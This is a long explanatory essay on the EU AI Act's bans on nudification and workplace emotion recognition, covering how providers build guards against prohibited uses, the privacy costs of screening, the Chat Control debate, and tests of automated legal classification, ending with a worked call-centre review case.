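**Medical images** can get past a guard that looks only for faces. A mammogram shows no face, but the file usually carries the patient's name, which makes her identifiable. A broad nudity filter would block the hospital's ordinary work. The hospital therefore needs a guard that takes account of the setting, with access limited to clinical staff and consent recorded in the patient's file. Medical professionals may also use such a system for diagnosis or treatment when a patient can't consent, for instance in an emergency, subject to medical and data protection law.

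The guard relies on the realism detector to identify **cartoons**. The recital excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body", so the drawing of the politician is outside point (ba), though defamation or other laws might still apply. A photographic face on a cartoon body is harder to classify. The recital's definition of realism refers to the person's face, voice "or" body, which suggests that a lifelike face could be enough, but its exclusion mentions only the body. A cautious provider would send that case to a reviewer or block it. A guard can't apply the cartoon exclusion to point (bb), which follows the 2011 directive's definitions.

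### The draft guidelines and the first enforcement steps

The European Commission published draft guidelines on both bans on 2 December 2026, the day the bans began to apply. According to its press release that day, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the draft explains how the bans apply and complements the 2025 guidelines on the other eight. The next day, William Fry called the recitals "for now, an important source" on how the safeguards test should work. The draft is still open for comment, so anything it contains on adequate safeguards could change, and the final version won't bind the courts. A provider that has to configure a guard this winter should start from recital 12 and treat the draft as a sign of how the Commission is likely to read that recital.

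On 2 December, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta as distributors, since people often reach nudification apps mainly through app stores, and also through search engines. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Lithuanian news report *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* (tv3.lt) notes that the answers could lead to an investigation and later a fine, but the request itself doesn't establish a breach.

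If an episode like Grok's happened again, the AI Office would handle the AI Act case as long as the chatbot was still part of X, a very large platform. The assessment would start with the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of X, but the AI Office could still investigate afterwards. For systems under the AI Office's sole supervision, a national authority can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. The Commission has also opened an online complaint tool for these systems.

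For small and medium-sized companies, William Fry notes, the maximum fine is the lower of 35 million euros and 7% of turnover, rather than the higher. A nudification app with a turnover of 2 million euros would therefore face a fine of at most 140,000 euros, and an order to leave the market would probably hurt it more.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics disagree about whether the ban goes too far or not far enough, most clearly over open models. Before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German organisation that studies automated decisions, warned that a ban under Article 5 could have side effects for open-source AI. It wanted lawmakers to define exactly when image, video and audio editing software would fall under the ban. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) instead calls on authorities to enforce the ban against misuse of open-weight models, whose parameters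 anyone can download.

The adopted text partly follows AlgorithmWatch's proposal. It excludes depictions of people who don't exist, as the organisation had asked, and it makes open-source release a factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable. But it is stricter about safeguards. AlgorithmWatch proposed to ban only systems whose providers neither built in adequate safeguards nor acted on misuse, whereas paragraph 1a requires providers to do both. The boundary for editing tools is also less clear than AlgorithmWatch wanted, because it depends on whether safeguards are adequate, which the law doesn't define in measurable terms. The best defence of that choice is that a fixed checklist would soon be out of date and would show providers the minimum they could get away with. However, it leaves small developers unable to find out whether their filters are adequate until an authority rules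 on them.

Open-weight models remain the weakest point, because a downloaded copy runs without the provider's screens. If someone retrains it to produce prohibited images and offers it to others, they become the provider of a system with a prohibited purpose. The law clearly covers them, but they are hard to find.

Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence whom Soares interviewed, objects to **the burden on victims**. She argues that people who create or share such images should have to prove consent, rather than victims having to prove its absence. The amendment partly shifts this burden to providers. Those whose systems are meant for intimate material need a way to demonstrate consent, and others need to show that their safeguards work. Michael McNamara, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led the work on the law, says in TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification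 apps takes effect* that victims used to have to seek a remedy after discovering an image, but "now we are stopping it at source".

His reply holds only where authorities can reach the source. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for such material, and found 50, including about one in six of the women. That count includes old search results and pages whose content may never have existed. The search found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. More important for the ban, it found "gateway" pages for 22 members, which placed links to AI generation tools beside the person's biography or portrait. A gateway page generates nothing itself, so it isn't obvious that its owner is a provider or a deployer. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such pages. Because many of the sites are small and offshore,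 they also want to impose duties on app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars.

Soares reported that many **national authorities** still lacked the legal power to enforce the ban when Parliament voted in June 2026. Some gaps have closed since then. Ireland's new AI law, for example, designates 15 supervisory authorities. The AI Office can act without waiting for national governments, but only on systems it supervises, which normally don't include a standalone nudification app that runs on someone else's model.

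**The definition of "intimate"** has also drawn criticism. Semenzin cites AI images showing Muslim women without their hijabs, which some would experience as a serious violation even though no listed body part is visible. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, objects that the identifiability requirement raises the threshold for protection. According to the regulation's recitals, narrow limits help make the ban a proportionate restriction on freedom of expression. They also help developers of guards, because a classifier can learn to detect listed body parts much more reliably than what a particular woman considers private.

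Finally, a provider might present an app to a store's reviewers as an ordinary photo editor and advertise its real use elsewhere. This wouldn't help much in a legal case, because the provider's advertisements count as evidence of the intended purpose, and the ban on general tools without adequate safeguards applies whatever purpose the provider states. But it could well get the app through a review that examines only the store listing. A store would do better to install the app and test what it produces, and to repeat the test after updates, because an app that runs on its owner's servers can change its behaviour after approval.

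## When screening users is itself surveillance

Recital 12's examples of safeguards against nudification include abuse detection, such as noticing an account that keeps rewording a refused request. To do this, the company behind the Lisbon photo editor has to remember what each customer typed. That invites an objection to guards in general:

1. A guard has to read what people write.
2. Some prohibited practices are visible only over time, so the guard has to keep histories.
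3. Insiders can search stored histories, thieves can leak them and authorities can demand them.
4. A guard against surveillance can therefore become a means of it.

Several design choices weaken one or another of these claims, but each one also gives up some detection.

### Reading without keeping

Every guard has to read what it screens, but this matters less for an AI assistant than for a messaging service. The assistant has to process the call-centre supervisor's request to answer it, so a guard on the same server adds a second purpose for data the company already has. A messaging company doesn't need to examine what two friends write to each other, so a scanner would give it information it otherwise wouldn't have.

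A guard can also **screen in memory**, scoring each request, allowing or blocking it, and then discarding the text. This leaves no record for anyone to search or demand later. But the guard can't connect one request with another, a user who challenges a block has no evidence to point to, and the operator can't test a new rule on past traffic.

One compromise is to keep data only from flagged cases. The European Union's interim regulation on scanning messages for child sexual abuse (*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) requires providers to delete data immediately if they find nothing suspicious.

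When a guard holds requests for human review, its false positives also harm privacy, because a stranger reads each one. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, adding a second stage would cut the permitted requests that reviewers read from about 10,000 to about 200. A more accurate guard can therefore be less intrusive, even if it analyses each suspicious message more closely.

Discarding the text doesn't remove every harm, since users can't check that it was discarded and may still hold back. The interim regulation's recitals call confidentiality a prerequisite for secure communication between abuse victims and a trusted adult. Someone who confides in a companion app may need the same assurance.

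### Keeping less, and showing less of it

A guard needs conversation history to detect some prohibited practices but not others. It can catch "rank these staff by how stressed they sound" from one message, but finding manipulation can require many turns.

**Short retention** limits what anyone can steal or demand, but hides slow patterns. A nightly PolyBuzz user might receive about 18 manipulative farewells in a month, and a guard that kept only seven days of history would find about four of them. It would also miss a company that scraped faces one small group at a time over a year.

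The guard could instead store only running totals for each user, which reveal much less than the conversations do. But a reviewer couldn't tell from the totals whether the app's pleas were part of a story the user had asked for.

Aggregate analysis can hide individuals. In differential privacy, a company adds random noise to each count it publishes, so that including or leaving out one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.105 when ε = 0.1. If each person adds at most one to the count, the standard method at that ε adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14.

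Suppose 3,000 users asked an assistant for staff mood scores last month. An error of 14 would hardly matter, and the vendor would learn that many customers misunderstand the ban. If only three users asked, the noise would hide them. The vendor couldn't use the count to stop anyone in either case, so this method can help improve a guard but can't replace one.

**Separating the reviewer from the user's identity** means the reviewer sees a code instead of the user's name, and a second person can look up the name only after the reviewer confirms a problem. This protects users from curious or vindictive colleagues. But the bans often depend on who the user is. A reviewer who doesn't know whether a request came from a call centre or a therapist can't decide whether the emotion ban covers it. Telling the reviewer the user's sector and job would help, although in a small firm those details might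 identify the user. The text of the case can also identify people, as "Dana, very tense" does.

None of these designs fully protects stored records from an authority with the legal power to demand them. The interim regulation expressly permits providers to keep flagged messages for up to 12 months to answer requests from police and courts about child sexual abuse offences. Other laws may require a provider to preserve data for longer.

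Deleting records sooner also wouldn't stop an operator from changing what the guard looks for. With a different rule, the call centre's guard could flag every employee who mentions a union as the messages arrive, without storing any other messages. This is the best argument for the objection's conclusion. To constrain the operator, a company could require two people to approve each new rule, keep a permanent record of rule changes, and let employee representatives inspect that record. These controls reduce detection only slightly, but they slow the response to new kinds of misuse.

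### Apple's plan to scan photographs on phones

**Screening on the user's device** lets the guard check text or pictures without sending them to anyone. Whether this answers the objection that screening is surveillance depends on what happens after a match.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. If the number of matches for an account passed a threshold, Apple staff would review them and could report the user. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022, as Tsai recalls in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025).

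Critics objected to making a person's own phone report on them. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an overview from the anoni.net community, cites a 2021 paper in which cryptography and security researchers argued that scanning on devices is in practice bulk interception spread across every device. The phone's owner can't easily check which images it scans for, so a government could press a company to add pictures of something else to the list.

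This criticism applies much less to a guard that blocks or warns without reporting anyone. Apple's separate Communication Safety feature, according to a commenter quoted by Tsai, is a way to keep children from receiving and sending nudity. An on-device guard against mood scoring could likewise refuse the supervisor's request without reporting it to anyone.

A guard on the user's phone would catch less than one on a server. A phone can run only a fairly small model, and a determined user could remove the guard or privately try different wordings to get past it. The provider couldn't compare activity across accounts and would have little evidence of how well the guard worked in practice. That lack of evidence is a serious problem for providers of photo editors, who have to show that their safeguards are adequate.

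### EU rules on message scanning in December 2026

The EU's long dispute over scanning private messages for child abuse material, often called "Chat Control", covers both voluntary scanning, which a provider chooses to do, and detection orders, which compel a provider to scan. The European Commission proposed detection orders in May 2022, including for end-to-end encrypted services, whose messages only the sender and recipient can read. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, an order could have lasted up to 24 months for abuse material and 12 months for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual abuse.

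That proposal is still under negotiation, so the EU has no general system of detection orders yet. Voluntary scanning is lawful only under a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. An earlier exception lapsed on 3 April 2026 after Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, failed to agree on an extension. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that the head of the EU police agency had expressed grave concerns about losing the exception. The Council completed its adoption of the new interim regulation on 23 July, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), and the exception now runs until 3 April 2028.

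The interim regulation covers services such as webmail and messaging, but not audio or end-to-end encrypted communications. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan, according to netzpolitik.org's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. They have to meet conditions that would be a demanding standard for any guard:

- They must use the least intrusive technology available and assess its effect on data protection beforehand.
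- Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content".
- A person must confirm previously unknown material or suspected grooming before the provider reports it.
- Providers must publish their false-positive figures every year and give users a way to complain.

The condition on text would probably rule out a policy-reading guard, which works by interpreting what a message means. A narrow classifier would be more likely to meet the condition, but it is worse at applying exceptions, so protecting privacy this way may lead to more wrongful flags.

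In the talks on permanent rules, Parliament wants scanning to be targeted and to require a judge's permission, but the Council and the Commission disagree (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). On 27 November the Irish presidency of the Council proposed making the voluntary exception permanent and adding detection orders aimed at individual users or specific parts of a service. These orders would cover both known and new material, and negotiators would consider grooming later, according to HeadTopics' *Chat scanning*, which summarises a report on the leaked paper.

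According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, both Parliament and the Council had rejected scanning encrypted content on devices. But the German Bar Association warned on 2 December that the presidency now wanted to drop the express protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary rules, which could allow such scanning after all. Member states' ambassadors discussed the legislation that day, and negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, though a deal was far from certain. If they fail, the interim regulation continues to apply until 2028.

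TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes an open letter in which more than 600 scientists from 34 countries oppose indiscriminate scanning. They argue that the technology for matching known images is less precise than its supporters claim, and that nobody can currently build a reliable system for detecting new material and grooming with error rates "below a few percent". With a false-positive rate of 1%, a service carrying 100 million messages a day would wrongly flag about a million of them daily. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation, considers matching known images effective and privacy-preserving, and its policy head says limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse.

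Most Article 5 guards resemble grooming detectors more than image matching, because there is no database of known mood-scoring requests to compare messages with. The scientists' doubts about accuracy therefore apply to these guards too. Their preferred remedy, screening only suspects, fits less well, since a vendor that followed it would have had no reason to screen the supervisor. But a guard that refuses her request and reports nobody does much less damage when it is wrong than a scanner that sends a user's name to the police.

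### Data protection and the ban on general monitoring

A company can't use Article 5 as permission to monitor its users. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the AI Act "shall not affect" the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the ePrivacy Directive. Under the GDPR, an operator needs a legal ground for screening, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on users. It may use the data only for compatible purposes. It must also collect no more data than it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs it. The interim regulation doesn't provide a legal ground under the GDPR, so a provider that scans for child abuse has to find one elsewhere.

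The ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rules protect communications between people, so they probably don't cover chats between a user and an assistant. They are more likely to apply if the assistant is built into a messaging service and its guard scans other people's messages.

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on intermediary services, such as social networks and hosting companies, to monitor the information they transmit or store or to look actively for illegal activity. It doesn't stop a company from screening voluntarily, and many AI vendors may not be intermediary services.

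Article 8 of the Digital Services Act could still matter when a platform has its own image generator, as X does with Grok. The article is in the liability chapter, which the AI Act leaves intact. X might argue that a duty to check every edit amounts to general monitoring. A regulator could reply that the duty concerns what X's own system produces, not what users post, and that the law doesn't prescribe any particular check. The regulator's argument seems stronger, especially if an output screen that keeps no history would satisfy the duty. No court appears to have decided the point.

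Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* states that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could follow and report cases of misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". The word "could" makes this optional, and the recital creates no exemption from the GDPR. The Lisbon company could probably justify keeping a short record of an account that kept rewording a refused request, but not an archive of every customer's photographs. It can instead use tests and overall counts to show that its safeguards work.

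### Guards that infer distress or age

Some guards infer personal facts in order to protect people. A companion app might look for signs that a user is suicidal, or is a child, and switch to more cautious replies. The legal position depends on what the guard infers and which data it uses:

| Inference | From the content of typed text | From a voice or face |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Not emotion recognition under the AI Act, but probably profiling under the GDPR | Emotion recognition, banned at work and in education without a medical or safety reason; probably also profiling |
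| Age | Not emotion recognition, but probably profiling | Not emotion recognition, and not one of the traits in the ban on biometric categorisation; probably also profiling |

A guard can count as emotion recognition even if its purpose is good. A school's tutoring app that detected despair in pupils' voices would need the safety exception, and the use would have to be strictly necessary. Voice analysis probably wouldn't meet that test if pupils' typed messages revealed the danger equally well. The ban doesn't apply outside work and education, but the Act still sets other duties for emotion recognition systems.

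Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, such as their health or behaviour. The GDPR allows it with a legal ground, but has stricter rules for health data, which could include a conclusion that a user is depressed. Article 22 also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Showing a helpline number is unlikely to be such a decision, but automatically alerting the police might be.

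EU law can accept inferences about age made for protective purposes. The interim regulation lets grooming detectors use risk factors "such as age difference" and the likely involvement of a child, subject to a right to human review.

A companion app could infer that a user is distressed, use that inference for one conversation, and then delete it. The guard would have to start again in the next conversation and could miss a gradual decline over several weeks. But keeping a permanent list of distressed users would be dangerous, because a sales team could use it to find the people least able to refuse an expensive subscription.

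## Why a guard cannot decide what is legal, and what it adds to legal review

When the guard at the call centre holds the supervisor's request, it has found signs of a prohibited practice. Whether the practice would be illegal is a matter of legal classification, the reasoned judgement that a given system or use does or does not meet every condition of a legal category. The argument for keeping the two apart has three premises:

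1. Article 5 prohibits the supply or use of an AI system, while a guard examines messages, outputs and actions.
2. Some conditions, such as purpose, proportionality and significant harm, depend on facts that never enter the data stream, and on judgement about those facts.
3. Only the courts can interpret the law with authority.

If all three hold, neither an alarm from the guard nor its silence settles whether anyone has broken the law.

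The premises aren't equally strong. The first is true, but a message and a use can be almost the same event. If the assistant had scored the team's moods even once, that would have been a use. Because the guard stopped it, the call centre probably hasn't used the system to infer anyone's emotions, however plain the request was. A legal finding would also concern the call centre, not the supervisor who typed the request, because the European Commission treats the company as the deployer rather than the individual employees who work under its control.

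The third premise proves less than it seems to, because in-house lawyers can't interpret the law with authority either, and companies still have good reason to use them. Until a court rules, every answer is provisional, so a company needs reasons that it can defend and later revise.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise. Each of the original eight bans has at least one condition or exception that turns on something that normally can't be learned from the traffic or the operator's records.

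### Tests of automated legal classification

Language models can already do some legal classification, and in one test the best model's ratings came close to those of a panel of legally trained people. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, for purposes such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance with the AI Act and the rest towards violations. Three people from a panel of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was that the system complied with a particular article. Ten language models then rated the same excerpts.

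Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the human median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.863. The human raters' agreement with each other was 0.651 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. The two measures differ, and the model's figure compares it with a median, which smooths out each rater's quirks, so the figures don't show that the model is better than the lawyers. But the human figure does show how much room the law leaves for disagreement. For example, one excerpt about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5.

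The weaker models erred toward leniency, which would matter for a guard. OpenAI's o3 mini rated systems as more compliant than the human median in 54.2% of cases and less compliant in 1.7%. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on their other three measures.

*AIReg-Bench* covers duties for high-risk systems, such as record-keeping and human oversight, but not the bans in Article 5. The newer *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) does cover the bans. A language model wrote 339 short descriptions of AI systems, 70 of which were meant to describe prohibited systems. A second model, which could look up relevant articles of the Act, then sorted the systems into four risk levels. It recognised 89% of the prohibited systems, and 86% of the systems it labelled prohibited were meant to be prohibited.

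Those percentages correspond to correctly identifying about 62 of the 70 prohibited systems and wrongly flagging about ten of the other 269. If only one system in 1,000 were prohibited, about 98% of the "prohibited" labels would be wrong at the same error rates.

The cases were also easier than real ones. Davvetas and colleagues told the first model to describe systems that clearly violate Article 5 and qualify for no exception. The sample entry they gave it lists the type of system as "Social scoring AI system", which a classifier could label with little legal reasoning. Another entry describes hidden audio that nudges shoppers towards high-margin products. It is labelled "prohibited" but mentions no significant harm, which the ban on manipulation requires. A model could match that label by overlooking the same requirement. When Hu and colleagues paired each prohibited case with a permitted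 one from the same clause, most models did little better than guessing.

The largest attempt to classify real products is appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of 628 German AI startups. Five language models voted on the risk level of the startups' 2,451 use cases, based on descriptions gathered from the web, and two people reviewed the results. The final label matched the models' vote for 501 of 559 startups, or 89.6%. Because the reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding, they may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Most of the errors they corrected were low-risk startups that the models had labeled high-risk.

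The other 69 startups had no conclusive classification even after human review, often because the published description left out a necessary fact. For example, one startup's description of its motion-capture software didn't show whether it could identify individuals. The study found no prohibited systems, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because a company is unlikely to advertise one on its website.

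An earlier study from the same group of organisations, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), classified 106 business systems under the draft Act and found 40% unclear, 42% low-risk, 18% high-risk and one possibly prohibited. Much of the uncertainty came from the draft's wording, which left unclear, for instance, when a company that screens payments for money laundering is acting on behalf of the police. The unclear share in the later study was about 11%, but the samples and methods differ too much to credit the final text with the whole improvement.

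These results weaken the second premise. Nothing in them suggests that software can never weigh proportionality, and models newer than the ones tested would probably do better. The missing facts are a separate problem. In every test, the model received a description of the system that somebody had written or assembled for it, whereas a guard receives a sentence about ranking the team from calmest to angriest. However well a model reasons, it can't tell from that sentence whether a medical opinion is on file.

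A company could build an AI system that questions the supervisor, retrieves the vendor's contract and drafts a legal finding. That system would be doing the reviewer's work, perhaps well, but someone at the company would still have to check the facts and take responsibility for the result.

### Law written as code

Article 5 consists of lists of conditions, so it is natural to try writing it as a program. Davvetas and colleagues turned their own reading of the article into a flowchart of questions about what a system does, and summarised the logic in a formula:

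∀s (Banned(s) ↔ ∃p (Performs(s, p) ∧ ProhibitedPractice(p)))

Under this formula, a system s is banned if and only if it performs some prohibited practice p. The formula has two weaknesses. It bans whole systems, but a general assistant doesn't become illegal everywhere because one call centre misuses it. It also leaves ProhibitedPractice(p) undefined, and defining it is the difficult part. Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary of "subliminal" is unclear. One of their generated systems shows "barely perceptible visual prompts to increase subscription upgrades", and they point out that such a prompt might flash by too quickly to influence anybody.

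Code is more useful if it can return "unknown" as well as true and false. The main conditions of the ban on inferring emotions might look like this:

```
prohibited = infers_emotions
         and uses_biometric_data
         and at_work_or_in_education
         and not medical_or_safety_reason
```

The result is false if any line is false, true if every line is true, and unknown otherwise. For the supervisor's request, the first three lines are true and the last is unknown, so the result is unknown. If she had asked about typed chats with no timing data, the second line would be false, so the result would be false too.

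A result like this gives a reviewer more information than a score of 0.91 would, because it identifies the missing fact. But the reviewer can't rely on the program to justify its definitions. The second line is there because the Commission reads "biometric data" into the ban, but a court might not. The last line reduces the test of strict necessity to one variable, which a person has to set.

Turning the law into questions can also change what it covers. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a decision tree for classifying systems under the Act and gave it to 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Two legal experts had checked the logic. The question on Article 5 asked whether the system was "intended to" carry out any of the listed practices. Several of the 11 people the researchers observed answered with possible misuse in mind,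 and often misclassified their systems as a result.

Schnitzer and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of phrasing, and partly blame Article 5's emphasis on actions and outcomes. But the participants had a point, because the Commission reads the bans as covering misuse too. A question about intended purpose is easier to answer but covers less than the law does.

The study also casts doubt on whether a decision tree can replace expert help. In the observed group, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool on their own. Of the 67 people who used it unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Only six clicked to see an expert's contact details, although the availability of an expert was the highest-rated kind of support. Companies therefore may not be able to rely on people to ask for help. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that classification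 requires a combination of legal, technical and domain expertise.

### When the law depends on the guard

The ban on nudification systems seems to contradict the argument altogether, because under the ban, whether a general image tool is legal can depend on its guard.

That is true of the guard's overall performance, but not of its individual decisions. If the Lisbon photo editor's output screen lets one prohibited image through, the company may still be acting lawfully, provided its safeguards are reliable overall. If the screen blocks that image but lets through a thousand other prohibited ones, the company may be breaking the law. The guard's log also can't show whether the guard is adequate, because it doesn't record what the guard missed. An authority makes that judgement, and a court could disagree with it.

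The EU's Court of Justice has examined a law that in practice requires automated screening. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), Poland challenged Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive. That article makes large sharing platforms liable for their users' uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified. In April 2022, the Court accepted that platforms with very many uploads would have to use automatic filters, and that checking uploads in advance restricts freedom of expression.

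The Court upheld the article because of the limits on it. A filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish unlawful from lawful content, and so could block lawful communications. The law also cannot require platforms to block material if they would have to make an independent legal assessment to find it unlawful. The directive also gives users a way to complain, and a person must review decisions to remove or disable uploads.

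Copyright filters have much the same problem as guards. A filter can match a film clip to a rightholder's copy, but the clip may be a lawful quotation or parody, just as analysing employees' voices may be lawful for a medical reason. The ruling allows filters as a first step, but only in cases that need no independent legal assessment, and relies on human review to correct their mistakes.

C-401/19 concerned a duty that legislators placed on platforms for what their users publish, so it doesn't govern a call centre that chooses to screen its own supervisors' requests. It might matter more for image editors, whose providers now have a legal reason to filter. If an authority demanded a screen that refused most medical and artistic nudes, a provider could cite the case against that demand. The ban is too new for any court to have considered that argument.

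### Misuse and change after launch

A legal classification made before launch has the opposite weakness, because it can be correct at first and wrong six months later. Suppose the call centre's lawyer approved the assistant in March for summarising customer calls. In May the vendor added a feature that analyses tone of voice, and in July the IT department connected the assistant to personnel files. Neither change required a new contract and nobody told the lawyer, so by September the approval no longer described the system.

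Paragraph 20 of the European Commission's 2025 guidelines requires compliance with the Act in every phase of a system's life, and "ongoing monitoring of and updates to" systems so that they don't come to involve a prohibited practice. A guard can do part of this ongoing work because it keeps running after a lawyer's review, which covers the system only as it was at the time.

Section 2.7 of the guidelines, on general-purpose systems, divides responsibility between provider and deployer. The provider should build in "effective and verifiable" measures against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate, and should exclude prohibited uses in its terms. The deployer shouldn't bypass the provider's guardrails. An employer who ignores the exclusion still breaches the ban.

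Under the guidelines, the provider should also act once it learns that a specific customer is misusing the system, for instance from a report or from its own checks on a platform it runs. An alarm can therefore change the provider's legal position without proving anything about the customer. If the provider's guard has flagged the same call centre 40 times and nobody has investigated, the provider will struggle to argue that it didn't know.

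Monitoring for misuse must also not amount to general monitoring of what deployers do. A vendor takes less risk if its guard looks for the uses that its terms exclude than if it stores every request in case one reveals misuse.

Small changes can alter a system's classification even if nobody misuses it. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of shift-planning software, which might be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers but could easily become high-risk if it starts to use employees' characteristics. That could be a change to one input field, which a guard could detect by comparing the fields in use with those the lawyer approved. The institute recommends that startups repeat the classification throughout a product's life. The startups in its study had about four use cases each, so a single classification per company wouldn't be enough even at the start.

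Agents make this harder because they choose their own steps. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and the help desk for the Act described its regulatory considerations on them as "only preliminary". "Agent" isn't a legal category in the Act. Companies therefore had no official answer on when an agent that starts to act differently needs a new classification.

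Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For a customer-service agent, the inventory might list searching a knowledge base, opening order histories and paying refunds. A planned-action check could compare each proposed call with the inventory. If the agent tried to open a personnel file, the check would hold the call, and the company would learn that its inventory, and perhaps its classification, was out of date.

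They go further for high-risk agents, concluding that an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Those requirements are separate from Article 5, but the same practical problem arises there, because a lawyer can't classify a system if nobody can say what it now does.

Like the pre-launch review, a guard misses some changes. It won't detect a practice that its rules don't describe, a court judgment that alters the meaning of a condition, or a sales brochure in which the vendor starts to advertise the assistant for "agent mood analytics". To catch these, someone still has to reopen the classification on a schedule, and whenever the law, the product or its marketing changes.

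### The call-centre request, from alarm to revised rule

The supervisor's request shows how the two kinds of check can work together. The guard holds the request on Monday morning, before the assistant opens any recordings. It records the matching rule, the rule's version and its source, Article 5(1)(f), and marks the medical and safety exception as unknown.

The supervisor receives a message saying that the company is reviewing the request, which rule it matched, and how she can add information. She can still use the assistant for ordinary summaries. A message accusing her of breaking the law would be wrong at this stage and would discourage her from explaining.

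The compliance officer first gathers the facts that the guard couldn't obtain. He asks the supervisor what the ranking is for and who will see it, and asks the IT department how the telephone system stores the recordings. The supervisor explains that two people have resigned from exhaustion and that she wants to find out who else is close to burnout. Her reason is sympathetic and sounds medical, so he passes the case to the company's lawyer instead of deciding it himself.

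| Condition | What the guard recorded | What the people established |
|---|---|---|
| The system infers emotions | The request asks for moods and a ranking by anger | The assistant's new feature can analyse tone of voice |
| It uses biometric data | Voice recordings are the input | The feature would process the employees' side of each call |
| It does so at work | The request refers to employees | The people concerned are current staff and two contractors |
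| There is no medical or safety reason | Unknown | She wants to detect burnout, with no medical device and no danger to life or health |

The lawyer finds that the use would be prohibited. On the Commission's reading, the exception doesn't cover detecting burnout at work, and the company could instead ask people how they are or look at their overtime. As far as anyone knows, the company hasn't yet used the system this way, but she suggests searching the assistant's logs since May, when the vendor added the feature, because a request might have gone through before the guard had a rule for it. She also suggests asking the vendor to switch the feature off for employees' voices.

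The officer then writes a short record of the request, the rule, the facts and who supplied them, the finding on each condition, the lawyer's name and the date. It also notes what would change the answer, such as a court ruling on the exception. It leaves out the recordings because nobody had to listen to them to reach the decision. If an authority asks about the case in two years, the company can show its reasoning as well as the block.

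The officer also revises the rule. The supervisor mentioned that she had nearly written "who sounds close to breaking point?", which the old version would have missed. He adds that phrase and several like it, tests the new version on last month's logs without letting it block anything, and then switches it on.

Two weeks later, a quality manager asks the assistant to "find the calls where customers sounded close to breaking point, and list who took them". The new version of the guard mistakenly holds the request because it involves an emotion, voice recordings and employees' names. The manager appeals.

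A second reviewer handles the appeal, since the officer who wrote the rule might want to defend it. She checks the telephone system and finds that it records customers and employees on separate channels, and that the analysis would use only the customers' channel. The ban doesn't cover customers' emotions, so she upholds the appeal and records the alarm as a false positive.

The manager still can't run the analysis yet. Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban is usually high-risk under the Act, and the company also needs a legal ground under data protection law to analyse its customers' voices. The second reviewer clears the request under Article 5 only and sends it to the data protection officer with a note of what remains open. If she had marked it simply "lawful", the manager might reasonably have taken that as permission.

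Finally, the officer narrows the rule so that it checks which audio channel the analysis would use, and holds the request if the channel has no label. He adds both requests to the guard's test set, the supervisor's as one to hold and the manager's as one that this rule should pass. From then on, nobody can change the rule without first running it on both.
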